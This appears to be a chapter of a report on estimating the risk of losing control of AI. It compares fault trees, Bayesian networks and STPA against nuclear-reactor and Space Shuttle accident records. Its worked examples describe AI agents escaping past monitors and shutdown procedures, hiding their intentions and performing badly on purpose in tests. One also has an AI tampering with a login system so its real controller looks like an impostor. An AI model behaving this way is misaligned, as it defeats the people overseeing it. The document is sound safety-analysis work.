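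However, in the same tests, the attempts it did make escaped notice more often than those of earlier models. A refusal is also evidence of a model's willingness, not of how well it could plan if it were willing. For systems in use today, an analyst could reasonably use values between the first two columns of the table. An estimate that runs to 2070 also has to include the last column, because future systems may be much better at finding the weakest path.

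## Checking such estimates against accident records

Nuclear power provides the best test of fault trees and event trees. Engineers have applied them to reactors for fifty years, and enough serious accidents have occurred to compare with the predictions. The comparison suggests that the methods are much better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk.

### The Reactor Safety Study

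In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted its fuel. This record showed only that the risk of a meltdown was probably below about 1.5% per reactor-year, by the rule used earlier for tests without failures.

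The commission therefore paid about $4 million for a calculation, and the results appeared in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years. The team drew event trees for failures such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees for the safety systems, using data about pumps, pipes, valves and human error. To estimate the harm, the team considered 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people nearby.

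The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors it expected by 1980. It put the chance of an accident at any of those reactors killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year. The executive summary gave the same chance for a meteor killing that many people in an American population centre. The team thought its probabilities could be five times too high or too low.

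Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. The study team may have made it too low by treating common-cause failures inadequately and dismissing fires and earthquakes as negligible, or too high by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. But the committee was certain that the margins of error were "greatly understated", because there were too few data and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The original study was also so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it.

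If a factor of five was too narrow for reactors, the 2026 estimate's interval for AI, about an eighth either way, is not believable.

Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by experience. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, which put that limit at around 1 in 100 per reactor-year, or 200 times the study's figure. Only the calculation supported the study's lower figure. Experience sets no useful limit on the probability of losing control of AI, so an estimate depends entirely on the calculation.

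In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the study's probabilities to compare designs, provided they took the criticisms into account.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators turned off the emergency cooling system, and part of the core melted.

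The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. But regulators and companies had kept focusing on the sudden break of a large pipe, assuming that systems designed for a large leak would also cope with a small one. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, says the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered such assessment important for licensing, new designs and research priorities.

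The accident is weaker support for the study's numbers. In *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island calculated that the chance of an accident within 400 reactor-years was 13% using the study's best estimates and 80% using its upper bounds. They concluded that the accident was within the study's predictions. But the 13% must cover a wider class of accidents than core melts, because a core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives only a 2% chance over the same period. An event with a 2% probability can happen, so one accident does not refute the core-melt figure, but it does not confirm it either.

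The study succeeded in finding weak points. For example, at Surry in Virginia, one of the plants it examined, the largest contributor to the risk was a problem with certain valves. A change in inspection procedures reduced the probability of an accident from this problem by a factor of 20. This improvement did not depend on whether the overall figure of 1 in 20,000 was right.

### Predicted and actual core damage

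Later experience allows a better test. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts five accidents that damaged a reactor core: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. The total is three if Fukushima counts once. The world's reactors had by then run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Plant models typically predict between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 such accidents per reactor-year, so even the highest rate implies only about one over that period.

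Whether the difference could be chance depends on the expected number of accidents, λ. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k of them is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The table applies this formula to 15,000 reactor-years.

| Predicted rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
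| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | Less than 0.001% |

The last column makes the predictions look worse than they were because it counts the three core melts at Fukushima as separate accidents, although one tsunami caused them all. This is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of barriers that fail together. With Fukushima counted once, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with the record, 1 in 20,000 is doubtful, and 1 in 100,000 is very hard to believe as a world average.

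Other researchers are more critical. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and expected more than one worldwide within the next decade. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concluded that the record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied over time and between regions. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which covered the Lewis review and earlier ones by the American electricity industry's research institute, had argued the opposite. It described the 1975 figures as probably pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

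The models have done worse on what happens after the core is damaged. They usually put a large early release of radioactivity at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which implies about 0.1 such releases so far. Sornette and colleagues count two to four. They also examined 99 nuclear incidents and accidents of all sizes, and found that the probability of a loss of at least S dollars follows a power law:

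P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

C is a constant. Under this formula, a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare, whereas the probability fell much faster in the models they compared it with. They concluded that the models underestimate the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. That factor is less certain than the core damage comparison, because the models date from the 1970s or earlier and the incidents include other kinds of nuclear facility.

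The gap between the two parts of the prediction makes sense, because analysts have plenty of data on the pumps and valves that keep a core cool but little on how a damaged plant behaves. In a bow-tie for loss of control, this is a reason to be especially cautious about the right-hand side, where the barriers would have to work in conditions nobody has experienced.

### Can different reactors share one record?

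The NRC objects to this kind of comparison. Dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and engineers have improved them after every major accident. Apostolakis (2014), then an NRC commissioner, compares the calculation in the talk *Beware of the Assumptions* to working out the risk of being US president. Assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, which is 1.9% a year, or 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work. That figure is a poor estimate for a modern president, who has far better protection than Lincoln had.

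The results also depend on what researchers count. The NRC lists estimates published after Fukushima that range from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 600 per reactor-year. The highest estimate covers only reactors with containment buildings similar to Fukushima's and counts the three melted cores as independent accidents. Another estimate includes 11 accidents worldwide, and another includes only three.

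The objection is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant today, but it does not show that earlier predictions were right, since those were about the plants that existed at the time. It also assumes that the industry has learned a great deal from its accidents, and the evidence is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on the database. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but that each incident was as likely as before to become a very large one.

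A fairer test of the 1975 figure uses only American reactors, because the study did not cover Soviet designs like Chernobyl's. Apostolakis reports one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 17%, so the record is consistent with the estimate. But the 90% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 1,300, so the record is also consistent with a risk fifteen times as high.

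### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, publicised the difference. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

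Over the whole programme, NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers could cite 24 successful flights, but that record is compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a review of shuttle safety, distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which comes from a belief in one's own competence, from "engineering" confidence, which comes from evidence. It recommends that NASA keep a numerical model of the risk, update it throughout the programme, and show the uncertainty in the result as a curve.

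NASA returned to numerical models, and its later assessments mostly put the risk between about 1 in 80 and 1 in 250 per flight. Near the end of the programme, its analysts used what they had learned to reassess the risk of the early flights, which they put at about 1 in 10. They estimated that improvements had since reduced the risk to around 1 in 90.

The retrospective figure may be too high. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the early shuttles look worse in hindsight than they were. But the engineers' judgement and the later models were far closer to the accident record than the managers' figure.

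### Several teams, one plant

Analysts can use accident records to test whether an estimate is accurate. They can also run a benchmark exercise, in which separate teams analyse the same system, to see whether the estimate depends on who made it.

In the late 1990s, the European project ASSURANCE asked seven teams to analyse the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often a given accident would happen differed widely, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. The teams agreed much more about which accidents would be the worst. They were analysing tanks, pipes and valves that they could inspect, so teams working separately on loss of control would probably disagree at least as much.

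An exercise like this would be useful for AI because it doesn't require any accidents. If a second team independently drew its own bow-tie for loss of control by 2070 and got 2% or 50% instead of 12.8%, readers would learn more about the uncertainty than from any number of simulation runs.

Aviation regulators set a target of no more than about one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need 114,000 years to fly that long, so manufacturers have to calculate the failure rate from component data. Airlines then fly so many hours that accident records are likely to reveal a badly wrong calculation. AI developers could adopt a similar target, but they would lack both the component data for the calculation and a safe way to discover that it was wrong.

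### Nuclear war by mistake

Nuclear war resembles loss of control more closely than a reactor accident does, because it has no accident record and depends on human decisions. Before their work on ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum wrote *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) with Hostetler. The paper uses fault trees to study how Russia or the United States might mistake a false alarm for an attack by the other and launch its missiles in response.

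The researchers had some data on Cold War false alarms and near misses, but none on how often leaders launch after a false alarm, because no leader ever has. Their range for the annual probability of such a war spanned more than a factor of a hundred.

One unknown can produce a range that wide, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose records show that a serious false alarm reaches national leaders once every ten years. If the chance that they respond by launching is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the annual risk is between 0.01% and 1%. Better records of false alarms would hardly narrow this range. For loss of control, the equivalent unknown is whether an AI system that could escape would try to, and better data on monitors would not settle that either.

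The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says the major challenges in applying probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear war are identifying the scenarios and assessing their probabilities and consequences. It suggests that narrower questions may be more useful to decision makers than the overall risk. One example is the probability that a detector at a border crossing picks up a given level of radiation. The report also says that people should validate models before using them, which is possible for the detector but not for the total risk of war.

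A comparable question about AI, which drills could answer, is how often staff can shut down a system within ten minutes of an alert.

### What nuclear engineers had and AI developers lack

Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a cooling system fails because they had failure records for its components. AI developers can collect similar data for some barriers, such as monitors, but not for causes, such as a system becoming deceptive.

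Near misses gave the engineers more evidence. The NRC runs a programme, required by Congress, that estimates how close each incident at an American plant came to core damage. Suppose ten incidents occur in 100 reactor-years, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. That amounts to 0.01 expected accidents, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, recommend combining this kind of evidence with plant models, because the models are weakest at estimating the total.

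The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 were near misses of this kind. To use them in the same way, an analyst would need the probability of each incident becoming a loss of control, and no agreed model exists for estimating it. The method also assumes that people notice near misses. Unlike a faulty valve, a deceptive AI system might hide its faults, so a low number of incidents would be weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a reactor.

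Nuclear analysts have also had time to correct their models. In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC described kinds of failure that analysts had not recognised well in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, and advised caution about any core damage figure below 1 in 100,000. Some revisions led to new rules. In 1988, 23 years before the Fukushima accident, the NRC required plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of power for a specified time, after risk assessments had shown how dangerous such a loss could be.

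A reactor design may stay in use for decades, so a ten-year-old analysis of it is still partly valid. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update AI risk models, but even at a well-funded institution, the system it had analysed might already be out of use.

Independent review is the easiest of these conditions to meet because it requires no accidents or new data. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, calls peer review an essential part of the process. The 2026 estimate for loss of control is easier to review than the Reactor Safety Study because outsiders can readily check its arithmetic.

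## Choosing between trees, Bayesian networks and control-structure analysis

For some ways of losing control of AI, a tree is the wrong tool, however good its probabilities are. Standard fault trees and event trees run in one direction, from causes to effects, and treat each event as something that either happens or doesn't. They handle the following badly:

- Feedback: an AI system may help build a more capable successor, which then speeds up the research further. A tree has no loops, so it can't show this.
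- Timing: an AND gate ignores the order of events, which matters when a shutdown can come too late.
- Gradual change: a slow loss of control may have no single event that a tree could include.
- Causes that influence each other: bad test results may persuade a developer to improve its monitoring, so an event in one branch changes a probability in another.
- Accidents in which nothing broke: every part may work as intended while the combination does harm.

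Analysts can work around some of these problems, for example by counting a late shutdown as a failed one. But when most of the danger comes from such problems, a different method will usually work better.

### From a fault tree to a Bayesian network

Bayesian networks suit causes that influence each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from parents to the variables they directly influence. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values, or a single probability if it has no parents.

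Suppose an agent tries to escape and succeeds only if a monitor and a shutdown procedure both fail. The monitor fails 20% of the time and the shutdown procedure 10%. A fault tree would join the two failures with an AND gate, and if they are independent, the agent escapes 2% of the time. An analyst can turn the tree into a Bayesian network by drawing an arrow from each failure to the escape and replacing the gate with a table, which sets the probability of escape at 100% if both safeguards fail and 0% otherwise. The overall probability of escape is still 2%.

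The analyst can now add a common cause that nobody can observe directly, such as the agent hiding its intentions.

```
      Agent hides its intentions
          │                │
          ▼                ▼
    Monitor fails    Shutdown fails
          │                │
          └───────┬────────┘
                  ▼
            Agent escapes
```

| Does the agent hide its intentions? | Monitor fails | Shutdown fails |
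|---|---|---|
| Yes (10% chance) | 65% | 55% |
| No (90% chance) | 15% | 5% |

These figures leave the overall failure rates at 20% and 10%, but the probability of escape more than doubles:

P(escape) = (0.1 × 0.65 × 0.55) + (0.9 × 0.15 × 0.05) = 4.25%

A fault tree can also include a shared cause, such as the administrator's password in the earlier example, which always defeated both safeguards. Hidden intentions, however, only make each failure more likely, which a Bayesian network can represent directly.

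A Bayesian network also lets the analyst reason backwards from new evidence. Suppose the monitor misses a forbidden action. The probability that the agent is hiding its intentions rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.65 / 0.2 = 32.5%, and the probability that the shutdown would fail too rises from 10% to about 21%. Investigators then discover that a technician had switched the monitor off for maintenance, so it would have missed the action whatever the agent's intentions. Both probabilities therefore return to 10%. To include this possibility, the analyst would add maintenance as a second parent of the monitor's failure.

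### Pilditch's network for AI catastrophe

Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022) presents an early network for AI risk. The network has 11 variables and estimates the probability that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Five variables have no parents, including whether AGI is affordable and whether the people deploying it can recognise its dangers. These feed into five others, such as whether the AI can get around human control and whether people have an incentive to build it.

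The estimated probability of existential catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. If AGI is built by 2070, the 2070 figure is 5.32%. These figures aren't comparable with the 12.8% for loss of control, which is a different event.

The most interesting dependence concerns the incentive, for which Carlsmith used a single figure of 80%. Pilditch keeps that figure if the dangers are hidden or absent, but lowers it to 1% if people can see that the AI is misaligned and beyond their control. At the central values, the network gives about 1.6%, close to the published result. Fixing the incentive at 80% raises this to 2.9%. Dependence between barriers usually raises an estimate, but here it nearly halves the estimate because people respond to the danger.

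But the 1% is a guess. If people would still want a visibly dangerous system 40% of the time, the estimate would be 2.2%. Pilditch, an expert in modelling, not AI, calls the incentive figures speculative and labels each probability as derived from logic, taken from earlier work or a placeholder.

### What a network costs

Carlsmith's chain needs six probabilities, while Pilditch's network needs 73, though 43 of those must logically be zero, which leaves 30 to estimate. A variable with n yes-or-no parents needs 2^n probabilities, so one with ten parents needs 1,024.

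The questions put to experts also become less familiar. One entry in Pilditch's table is the probability that people would want an AI, given that they know it has the right goals, could cause a catastrophe and is beyond human control. Few experts will have a considered answer. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependencies can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

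Standard networks can't contain loops either. Pilditch's inputs change from year to year, but what happens in one year has no effect on the next, so a near-disaster in 2040 would not make anyone more careful in 2041. A dynamic Bayesian network fixes this by repeating the diagram for each year, with arrows from one year to the next, but this again multiplies the number of probabilities needed.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

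American hospitals used a machine learning model to decide which patients needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients had spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Unsafe at any AUC* as an example of poor risk perception. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A fault tree of component failures would have missed the problem because the software worked as designed.

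Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, developed a method for finding such problems. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, whether or not anything broke, and gives no probabilities. The analyst draws the system as one or more control loops:

```
         Controller ◄──────────┐
             │                 │
             ▼                 │
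          Actuator           Sensor
             │                 ▲
             ▼                 │
     Controlled process ───────┘
```

For example, the controller could be a company's staff, and the controlled process could be an AI agent together with the business system it works in. The actuator is whatever carries out the staff's decisions, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown. The sensor might be a log of the agent's actions.

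STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the ways in which each control action, or its absence, could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

### STPA applied to loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a simple loop in which humans control a system containing AI. (This is not the Barrett who drew ASI-PATH.) In its worked example, an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. The table shows the four kinds of unsafe control action.

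| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | Staff keep using an agent that misses threats |
| Taken when not needed | Staff update the agent unnecessarily and introduce new errors |
| Taken at the wrong time | Staff withdraw a faulty agent too late |
| Lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff withdraw the agent but put it back into use too soon |

They then looked for causes in each part of the loop:

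- The controller's rules: regulation lags behind the technology, or staff know they should switch a system off but can't bring themselves to because the business depends on it. Organisations may also relax a rule after a quiet period that was only luck.
- The controller's beliefs: staff may be wrong about the AI's goals, or may underestimate its abilities because it performed badly on purpose in tests. Overestimating them is dangerous too, since people then rely on the AI for work it can't do.
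- The AI system itself: it may have different goals and obey only when that suits them. It might also refuse an order because it correctly sees that obeying would be unsafe.
- Sensors and actuators: feedback may be late or false. An AI might also interfere with the login system so that the real controller appears to be an impostor.

Few of these causes are component failures, so an analyst who began by asking which safeguards might break could miss them, especially the reluctant staff. Barrett and colleagues also describe how control can weaken long before an accident, as people become complacent or their understanding of a changing system goes out of date. They recommend regular audits to check for this weakening, so the method suits gradual loss of control better than a tree does.

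The study covers only human controllers and a system already in use, so it leaves out development, AI controllers and self-improving AI systems. It also excludes collusion between agents. The researchers leave open whether their framework would work for superintelligence. If nobody can control such a system, there is no adequate control structure to draw, but they think discovering this could be a good reason not to build it.

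They found the method straightforward to apply to their own example, but this does not show that it finds more than other methods. They cite an earlier study of an AI coding agent in which STPA identified causes that unstructured analysis might miss. They did not compare the method with a well-made fault tree, which would be a harder test.

### Should anyone multiply failure probabilities?

If safety is a property of the whole system, as Leveson argues, adding or multiplying the failure rates of its parts does not measure it. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations often assume each failure is improbable, multiply the probabilities and dismiss the risk because the result is tiny. A component's failure probability may come from its manufacturer and may hold only with proper maintenance. Their example is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients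 in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design and poor risk assessment led people to discount the early incidents.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* accepts Leveson's point about systems but still defends using numbers. It argues that they make it easier to compare dangers, weigh them against benefits and decide where safeguards are most needed. It also warns that people give numbers too much weight when they look precise.

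Leveson argues convincingly that reliable parts do not prove a system is safe. The argument is weaker against fault trees in general, because a basic event does not have to be a broken part. "Staff are unwilling to shut the system down" can be a basic event too. STPA also leaves developers to decide which causes to address first. Barrett and colleagues' table lists about two dozen causes in no order of importance. A developer who can afford to fix only three is, in choosing them, estimating how likely and how harmful each cause is, even without writing down a number.

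### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that fault trees can be insufficient because an AI model, unlike a power grid, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour, and a capable system may fail in ways that nobody had listed. A compromise is to estimate probabilities in rough bands.

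The Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework begins with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors go through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. They take one item at a time, such as the ability to plan, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms would become possible. They consider harms from the system doing something dangerous well and from it doing something useful badly.

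Next, they trace paths from these properties to harm and from harm back to the properties, recording their assumptions. They assign each scenario a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is sensible for a first survey of the dangers. Probability bands also discourage the false precision of an interval like 11.3% to 14.4%. If each band covered a factor of ten, the 12.8% estimate and the 37.7% estimate for fully dependent barriers would fall into the same band.

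But bands become very wide when analysts multiply them. One formula in the framework multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. If all three are between 1% and 10%, the result is anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A developer could not use a range that wide to tell whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

### What 22 experts concluded in 2026

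In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. They report no consensus on whether trees, Bayesian networks or another method best suits each kind of AI risk.

Many participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, partly because each added input creates more possible dependencies. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and the 23 inputs on the left side of the 2026 estimate form 253. Most current models assume that all such pairs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Most also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

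The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. Two models may give very different estimates of the total risk but both show that one safeguard helps more than another, which may be all a developer needs to know. When models disagree, comparing them can reveal which assumption matters most. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share sources.

The purpose also determines how complete a model has to be. An incomplete model gives something like a lower limit on the risk, which may be adequate for comparing safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper limit.

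The workshop did not solve the problem of validating models of events that have never happened, but participants suggested some partial checks:

- Run a sensitivity analysis, and check whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the figures.
- Test single steps by experiment. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's assumption.
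- Keep a list of assumptions with the evidence for each, and revise the model when one fails or when a much more capable AI system appears.

Experiments are the most valuable of these because they can show that a figure is wrong.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| Which of many possible dangers deserve closer study? | Systematic hazard search with bands |
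| How could people lose control even if every part works? | STPA |
| Which combinations of failures are enough for an escape? | Fault tree |
| What could happen after an escape? | Event tree |
| How do shared causes or new evidence change the probability? | Bayesian network |

An analyst will often need more than one of these methods. STPA or a hazard search is a sensible first step because neither requires numbers and both can reveal causes that a tree would otherwise omit. The analyst can then draw a fault tree that includes those causes and look for any that affect several branches. If a few do, only the branches they affect need to become a Bayesian network, and the rest of the tree can keep its simple gates.

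Suppose STPA shows that a company's staff hesitate to shut an agent down during busy periods, and also loosen the monitor then to avoid false alarms. A fault tree with separate boxes for the two safeguards would omit this shared cause. In a Bayesian network, "busy period" becomes a parent of both failures. This adds only a few probabilities, most of which the company can estimate from its own records and drills.

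It helps to keep the network small, with no more than two or three parents for each variable. If the experts can't answer the questions in a table, the analyst should simplify the diagram instead of guessing. A sensible alternative is to calculate the result twice, as earlier, first assuming the safeguards are independent and then assuming they are fully dependent, and report both.

For gradual loss of control, regular audits are usually a better starting point than a probability estimate. They can check whether staff still understand the system, still receive accurate information about it and could still switch it off without ruining the business. Results that get worse each year are a reason to act, even if nobody can say when control would be lost.

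## Using an estimate in decisions about AI

Some decisions require only the structure of a fault tree, but others require a roughly correct probability for the top event. An estimate that is good enough for finding a weak point may be far too uncertain to show that a system is safe.

### From missing safeguards to acceptable risk

Finding missing safeguards is the least demanding use because it needs no probabilities. The minimal cut sets in the password example showed that one event would defeat both the monitor and the shutdown procedure. The developer can fix this weakness without knowing how likely the event is.

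Ranking safeguards requires numerical estimates, but many of the errors in them cancel out when the safeguards are compared. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of an agent's escape attempts and the shutdown procedure fails 10% of the time. The developer can afford either a better monitor, which would miss 20%, or more drills, which would reduce shutdown failures to 7%. The table shows how often an attempt would get past both safeguards.

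| How the safeguards fail | Now | Better monitor | More drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Together as often as possible | 10% | 10% | 7% |

If the safeguards fail independently, the better monitor is the right choice. This would still be true if the developer had overestimated the chance of an escape attempt a hundredfold, because that chance multiplies all three figures equally. It would also be true if both current failure rates were badly wrong, as long as the better monitor halves one and the drills reduce the other by only 30%.

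Dependence between the safeguards reverses the ranking. In the second row, the better monitor doesn't reduce the risk, because it still fails every time the shutdown fails. The two options are equal if there is about a one in five chance that the safeguards are fully dependent, and the drills are better if the chance is higher.

The ranking of the six threats in the 2026 estimate also depends on whether the barriers are assumed to be independent. People using AI as a weapon is the second most likely path to loss of control if the barriers are independent, but the least likely if they are fully dependent.

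Comparing two plans is harder if one costs more than the other. Suppose that delaying a new model by six months would reduce the risk of losing control by a quarter. If the risk is 12.8%, the delay removes 3.2 percentage points, which would justify a very large cost. If the risk is 0.1%, it removes 0.025 percentage points. The delay ranks better on risk alone in both cases, but deciding whether it is worth the money requires knowing the size of the risk.

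Testing an estimate against an acceptable level is the most demanding use, but even a very uncertain estimate can sometimes show whether the risk is acceptable. If the limit were 1% by 2070, the 2026 estimate would exceed it both in the redrawn diagram with shutdown as a barrier (4.0%) and with fully dependent barriers (37.7%). If the limit were 10%, the result would depend on which diagram the analyst drew.

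### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs a small probability, and small probabilities have a special problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the catastrophe, its actual probability is:

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

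In their example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is the product of these two probabilities, which is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

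For AI, suppose a developer claims six barriers that each fail one time in ten. Multiplying them gives a one in a million chance that an escape attempt succeeds. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because the barriers share a weakness, and attempts would then succeed 10% of the time, the probability is:

(0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.5%

A seventh barrier of the same kind would reduce the calculated figure to one in ten million but leave the total at 0.5%, so the developer would do better to look for the flaw.

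Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite findings that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals were flawed, and that audits found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets. None of these figures is the error rate for AI risk models, but the 2026 estimate was calculated in a spreadsheet, and its severity calculation was wrong.

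To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into the background theory, the model and the calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

Suppose the three parts of an argument have a 90%, 70% and 95% chance of being correct, which are invented values. The argument then has a 60% chance of being sound. Making certain that the arithmetic, the 95% part, is correct raises this only to 63%. For loss of control, the model is probably the weakest of the three parts, since a tree can have the wrong gates or omit a route.

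One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but correcting a figure of one in a billion can barely lower it. The argument has much less effect on the 12.8% estimate, which could be too high or too low by a meaningful amount. If that analysis has a 30% chance of being unsound, the total is about 15% if the true probability would then be 20%, and about 10.5% if it would be 5%.

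Although no argument is certain, a second, independent argument can help show that a risk is small. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. However, two safety arguments for the same AI system could easily rely on the same tests, in which case the second adds much less.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a probability. Signing is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists loss of control as one of four risks every signatory must assess. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and losing any one of these abilities is enough to meet the definition.

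Signatories to the code have to model how each risk could arise, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But the estimate can be in words, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact. Signatories also have to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and experts do not agree on what it covers.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the rules on modelling and estimation a major advance over what companies were doing. The claim is more convincing for modelling than for estimation, because a developer has to write down the paths to harm and other people can then look for missing ones, whereas a verbal estimate gives them much less to check.

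The code also requires companies to decide in advance what risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets that standard with a safety margin. The margin must allow for people circumventing safeguards and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Companies set the standard themselves, mainly in terms of what a model can do, although they may include risk estimates.

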